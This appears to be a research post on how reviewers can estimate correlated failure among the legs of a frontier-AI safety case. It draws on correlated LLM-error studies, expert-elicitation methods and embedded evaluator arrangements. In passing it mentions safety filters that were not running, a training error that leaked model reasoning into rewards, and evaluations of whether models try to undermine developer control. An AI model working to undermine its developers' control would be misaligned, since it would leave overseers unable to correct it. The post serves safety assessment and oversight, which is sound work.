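Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the platforms where contractors chat with the company's models to give feedback. Anthropic later found that its bioweapon filters had not been running there, and concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, though it thought the gap itself was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

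The reviewer's figures only partly allow for unlisted causes. The inability leg's 2% chance of failing when elicitation is not weak covers every other reason it might fail, but the calculation treats those reasons as independent across legs. If they overlapped as much as possible, all three legs would fail together in 2% of the cases where elicitation was not weak. The total would then be 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.0032 ≈ 0.022, about seven times the original figure. Without an assumption about how much unlisted causes overlap, the procedure gives only a range, from 0.0032 to 0.022.

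The usual remedy is a residual term, an extra probability that something unlisted defeats every leg. Nuclear analysts use a similar term when they set a minimum probability that several operator actions fail together. Anthropic's August report also has a separate term for harm through unlisted pathways, which the company argues is small. The blog post calls this argument unsatisfying and summarises it as the company having done its best to think of pathways.

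Reviewers might find the residual easier to estimate if they were asked two questions: how likely the list is to leave out a serious shared cause, and how likely such a cause is to defeat every leg. They have some evidence on the first, since Anthropic found the missing filters, the faulty test environment and the leaked reasoning within about a year. None of these is known to have defeated three legs at once, so the second probability should be much lower. With invented answers of 30% and 1%, the residual is 0.003, and the chance that all three legs fail rises from 0.0032 to about 0.0062.

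This does not remove a difficulty that Barrett and colleagues describe. A safety case has to assess the risk from its remaining doubts, but no one can properly assess a hazard they can't foresee. They suggest relying more on resilience, which means limiting the damage when something unexpected happens. The residual also makes up a growing share of the estimate as the developer fixes the listed causes. If the developer could rule out weak elicitation completely, the listed causes would contribute 0.000024, and nearly all the remaining risk would be the 0.003 that the reviewer guessed.

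That is still better than leaving the term out, which amounts to guessing zero. But reviewers should settle on the residual before they see the calculated total, because afterwards they could easily adjust the residual until the total looked acceptable.

### Reporting a range

Reviewers will disagree, and how the analyst combines their answers affects the result. Suppose Nadia and Paul each judge the legs. For the case where elicitation is not weak, both give the same chances of failure as in the earlier example.

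| | Nadia | Paul | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of weak elicitation | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Inability leg fails if elicitation was weak | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Safeguards leg fails if elicitation was weak | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Propensity leg fails if elicitation was weak | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| All three fail | 0.0154 | 0.0002 | 0.0078 |

Averaging the reviewers' inputs first gives the same numbers as the original example, and therefore a joint probability of 0.0032. Calculating each reviewer's joint probability and then averaging gives 0.0078, more than twice as much. The second method, which Murray and colleagues also used for cyberattacks, is better because Nadia is more pessimistic than Paul about every input.

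The analyst would then report the average of 0.0078 with the range from 0.0002 to 0.0154, a factor of more than 70. Adding the residual of 0.003 to both reviewers' figures narrows the range to 0.0032–0.0184, a factor of about six. The reviewers then seem to agree much more closely, but only because both figures include the same guess about unlisted causes, so the analyst should publish the range with and without the residual.

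## Could an outsider check the reviewers' estimates?

Suppose a developer uses such a procedure and reports a 0.8% chance that all three legs of its safety case fail together. Good records can show an outsider whether the reviewers followed the procedure. Checking whether 0.8% is accurate is harder, because nobody can look up the right answer. The best evidence would be that the same reviewers had judged dependence well on questions with known answers.

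### What a file would have to hold

Cooke and Goossens set four conditions for treating experts' judgments as scientific data. All the data and calculations must be open to review, and competent people must be able to reproduce the result (scrutability or accountability). The experts' numbers must be tested against real data (empirical control). The method must encourage experts to state their true opinions and not bias the result (neutrality). Nobody may judge an expert before seeing how that expert performs (fairness).

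The parties also agree on the method before they know the result. Anyone who then rejects the result has to show that the method broke one of the conditions. This matters a lot for joint failure, because a developer who chose afterwards how to average Nadia's and Paul's judgments from the earlier example could more than halve the published risk.

A file that met these conditions would need roughly the following.

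| What the file holds | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact questions, with the definition of each leg's failure | See whether all the reviewers were judging the same event |
| Each reviewer's first and final answers, under a name or a code | Rerun the calculation and see who changed their mind after discussion |
| The reasons for each answer, and the causes that reviewers considered and dropped | Dispute a particular cause |
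| Each reviewer's answers to the seed questions, and the scores | Judge how much the reviewers' numbers deserve to count |
| The rule for combining answers, with the date the parties agreed on it | Confirm that nobody chose it after seeing the answers |
| Statements from reviewers who disagree with the result | Find objections that the average hides |
| Each reviewer's ties to the developer, and the documents they could read | Look for bias and blind spots |

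In the Delft studies, Cooke and Goossens publish the experts' names and qualifications but not which expert gave which answers. They always record the experts' reasoning and sometimes publish it. Labelling answers with codes instead of names makes it easier for a reviewer to be blunt about a company that might hire them again. But an outsider can't tell whether the most optimistic answer came from the person with the closest ties to the company. The file could list those ties next to each code, but on a panel of five that might reveal which expert each code stands for.

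Except for the seed scores, everything in the table only helps an outsider check the process. Colson and Cooke complain that high-level committees usually ask people to trust their members' credentials rather than a record of accurate predictions. A complete file without seed scores would have the same weakness. Cooke and Goossens say that if an analyst can't find relevant seed questions, the study should have a more modest goal. It can survey the range of views in a field, or give equal weight to experts from each interested group, as the joint European and American panels on reactor accidents did.

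### Seed questions about dependence

A seed question about dependence needs a pair of events that have each happened many times, sometimes together and sometimes apart. AI research has many such pairs, because researchers run many language models on the same test questions and record every answer. An analyst could ask, "Models A and B each got 20% of these questions wrong. Of the questions A got wrong, what share did B also get wrong?"

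If the two models' errors were independent, the share would be 20%. A reviewer gives quantiles for the share, and the analyst looks up the true value. The classical model's scores apply unchanged because the reviewer estimates the conditional probability directly.

Published studies show that reviewers would usually be wrong to assume independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two datasets of model answers. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages aren't the conditional probability in the seed question, because they cover only cases where both models were wrong. But the data are public, so an analyst could calculate that probability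 from them.

Failures can overlap even among many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If 15 models with independent errors were each right only half the time, they would all be wrong on about one question in 33,000.

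Some of this overlap may come from the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. It suggests that shared biases from training, shared misconceptions or flawed questions could explain these errors. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. An analyst should therefore check the official answers before using such data, or the seed questions will partly measure how well reviewers guess the mistakes in the test.

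Seed questions should also be hard enough to distinguish stronger reviewers from weaker ones. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested two ways of predicting which models fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compared all 703 pairs of models on ten other sets of questions. Their measure of shared failure is 0 if two models give the same wrong answer only as often as expected by chance, and its maximum is 1.

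Similarity of meaning did not help predict which models would fail together. Shared failure was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. Tieman and Markou did better by using file compression to compare the models' answers, since two texts with the same patterns take up less space when compressed together. Shared failure fell from 0.167 for the pairs most similar on this measure to 0.086 for the least similar, which was still above chance. A reviewer who thinks two models are independent because they say different things would do badly on seed questions like these, and could make the same mistake about two legs that look different.

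The pairs also have to be independent, because the calibration score assumes they are. Two pairs that share a model are not independent, so Tieman and Markou resample whole models instead of pairs in their statistics. Their 38 models would provide at most 19 pairs with no model in common, which is enough for a seed set, since many panels have used about ten questions.

A panel should also have to estimate correlations better than a simple formula does. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a formula based on a few facts, such as the models' accuracy and whether they had the same developer, explained between about a third and three-fifths of the variation in agreement. Such a formula would miss some cases badly, though. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly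 stated link between them. That pair would make a good seed question because it tests whether reviewers allow for causes they haven't been told about.

Reviewers could look up published results or ask a language model that has seen them. The analyst can prevent this by writing new questions and running the models only after the reviewers have answered.

Safeguards would be closer than exam questions to what a safety case is about. But Alotaibi and Ahmed measured 21 pairs of safeguards and could not distinguish the overlap in any pair from the overlap they found with no safeguard, so an outsider can't yet use their figures to tell a good judge from a bad one.

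### Would the skill carry over?

Cooke and Goossens leave it to the person commissioning a study to decide whether the seed questions are relevant enough. They cite evidence that people's scores on general-knowledge questions don't predict their scores in their own field. They considered it still unsettled whether the differences between experts persist beyond the seed questions.

There are good reasons to doubt that a high score on the seed questions shows skill at judging dependence between legs. Two language models miss the same question because they learned from similar text or because the question is hard, whereas two legs fail together because of something like a weak red team. Someone who knows the families of language models well could score highly on the seed questions without knowing anything about red teams.

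Rarity is another problem, but the analyst can do something about it. Suppose two models each get 1% of 12,000 questions wrong. Both should be wrong on about one question if their errors are independent, and on about 17 if P(B|A) is 14.5%. We can distinguish these cases by counting the shared errors. If each model gets only 0.1% wrong, the expected numbers are 0.01 and 1.7, and we learn very little from a count. So the analyst can use existing test sets for seed questions about events as rare as one in a hundred, which is rarer than the 5% that reviewers gave each leg in the earlier examples.

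Developers could create seeds that look much more like the real thing. They could train, say, 50 versions of a model with hidden abilities or hidden ways past the filters, and have the usual teams assess each one without knowing what was planted. If the inability assessment was wrong for 20 versions, and the safeguards assessment was also wrong for 8 of those, the estimated probability that the second is wrong when the first is wrong would be 40%. The exercise would be expensive, the 95% confidence interval would still be wide (about 19% to 64%), and planted flaws may differ from natural ones. But reviewers would be predicting whether assessments fail together, which is the judgment a safety case requires. Nobody seems to have used planted failures to score people's judgments of dependence.

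Seed scores also can't show whether a reviewer answers the other questions honestly, because the classical model rewards honesty only on the questions that the analyst will score. A reviewer who can tell a seed question about exam errors from a question about the legs of the developer's argument can answer the first carefully and shade the second in the developer's favour.

### The case against putting numbers on safety arguments

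Some safety engineers doubt that anyone should calculate confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods for NASA. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. For nine methods they found a case with an implausible answer. The other three had no worked example they could test this way.

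One case concerns a method by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. The argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, which is a good reason only if the list of hazards is complete. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Raising the 85% to 99.9% increases the result only to 90.0%, and lowering it to 0.1% reduces the result only to 86.4%. Someone nearly certain that the list was incomplete would not be 86% sure that the system was safe.

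Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would not allow this, because an argument that relies on an almost certainly incomplete list would fail their soundness check before any calculation. For the other two cases, their method multiplies the 90% confidence that the listed hazards are gone by the confidence in the list. That gives 76.5% for a list with 85% confidence and 89.9% for one with 99.9%, which are much more sensible.

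They also argue that avoiding numbers can be dangerous, because people interpret words differently, as decision makers did with the phrase "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they concede that numbers can mislead too. Before the space shuttle Challenger disaster, managers trusted calculated risks over their engineers' worries about the seals.

The reply deals with the counterexample, but Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was the lack of evidence. They say that anyone who proposes a method must show that typical analysts get trustworthy results with it, and that a plausible example doesn't show this. They suggest testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether harmless differences in how people write the argument change the result, and whether low confidence predicts accidents.

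The procedure for the coding agent's three legs responds properly to extreme inputs. If reviewers were 99.9% sure that elicitation was weak, the chance that all three legs fail would be 0.064, and if they were 99.9% sure that it was not, the chance would be 0.00009. But the result also depends on how people describe the problem. Splitting weak elicitation into a mild and a severe version doubled the earlier result, although the reviewer's average answers stayed the same.

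Repeatability is also a worry. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students judged the strength of conclusions on a verbal scale. When a student judged the same conclusion again from the same premises, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 step. One step on the nuclear analysts' scale of dependence matters a great deal if the failures are rare. A developer could measure repeatability by giving the same file to two separate panels.

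Outsiders can't yet check the estimates against accidents, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. The practical checks are repeatability and seed scores.

### Who picks the reviewers and what they can see

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification with experts*, advise that the analyst and facilitator of a formal elicitation should be neutral about the decision it informs. They report that current protocols recommend four to ten experts, and that neither credentials nor peer recommendations predict how well someone judges uncertain facts. They suggest recruiting people who differ in knowledge, experience and background.

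Outside assessments of frontier AI don't work like this yet, because developers decide who gets access, but the terms have improved quickly. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment, they saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

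Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced different terms on 15 October. A METR team now has access much like an employee's, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic can't veto the reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

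OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The terms also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

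Limited scopes make dependence especially hard to judge, because a shared cause may lie outside any one assessor's scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which bear mainly on a propensity leg. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Both groups could do excellent work without learning that the same team built the alignment tests and the filter tests. At least one reviewer needs to know, for every leg, who ran the tests, what software they used and which model graded the results.

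Redactions can also hide a shared cause. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it can't share publicly, but the leak of written reasoning into training rewards was a training error that could have weakened several legs. METR's November review offers a partial solution. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted text. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

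A file on dependence could go further by giving the probabilities that reviewers assigned to each redacted cause. An outsider would then see that a hidden cause accounted for, say, 70% of the chance of joint failure, and could ask a regulator with full access to look at it.

### Asking whether the dependence is small enough

If reviewers can't defend a particular number for P(B|A), the analyst can instead calculate how much dependence the safety case allows. Suppose the inability leg has a 0.05 chance of failing, and the chance that both it and the safeguards leg fail must stay below 0.01. The joint probability is 0.05 × P(B|A), so the reviewers need only judge whether P(B|A) is below 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2.

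Littlewood and Povyakalo similarly let a regulator ask whether a doubt below some limit is believable. The next table shows how the limit changes with the strength of the inability leg if the safeguards leg has a 0.05 chance of failing by itself.

| Chance that the inability leg fails | P(B\|A) must be below | What the reviewers have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | One leg's failure makes the other's less likely |
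| 0.1 | 0.1 | It less than doubles the other's chance of failing |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | It less than quadruples it |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | It raises it less than tenfold |
| Under 0.01 | No limit | Nothing about dependence |

If the limit on joint failure were 0.001 and the inability leg had a 0.05 chance of failing, P(B|A) would have to be below 0.02. The safeguards leg's overall chance of failing is 0.05, so the case would miss the limit even if the legs were independent. The developer would need a stronger leg or a third one, and asking reviewers about dependence between these two would be pointless.

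A yes or no is easier to give than a number, but it can mislead. If seven of ten reviewers think P(B|A) is 0.1 and the other three think it is 0.6, a majority will say it is below 0.2. But the average is 0.25, which makes the joint probability 0.0125 and puts it over the limit. The same problem can arise with a single reviewer who thinks the dependence is probably weak but might be very strong. The analyst should therefore ask for the average of the possibilities, and the parties should agree beforehand to decide by that average.

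In the earlier example, the reviewer gave 15% when asked directly, but the causes they had listed implied 28%. The first figure passes the test and the second fails it, so the result depends on which is right, and the disagreement is worth the time it takes to resolve. If the figures had been 8% and 15%, both would have passed, and the analyst would not need to resolve the disagreement.

The threshold also gives critics a specific claim to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors should try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims, and "P(B|A) is below 0.2" is such a claim. A critic could refute it with a single cause. In the same example, weak elicitation alone brings P(B|A) to 27%, and a cause that always defeated the safeguards would need to account for only a fifth of the inability leg's failures. The developer has the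 harder task of showing that P(B|A) stays under 20% when all causes are counted, including the unlisted ones.

If the reviewers can't agree that the dependence is below the limit, they can defend only the worst-case figure of 0.05. That is five times the limit, so the second leg gets no credit until the developer removes a shared cause or produces better evidence that the legs fail independently.
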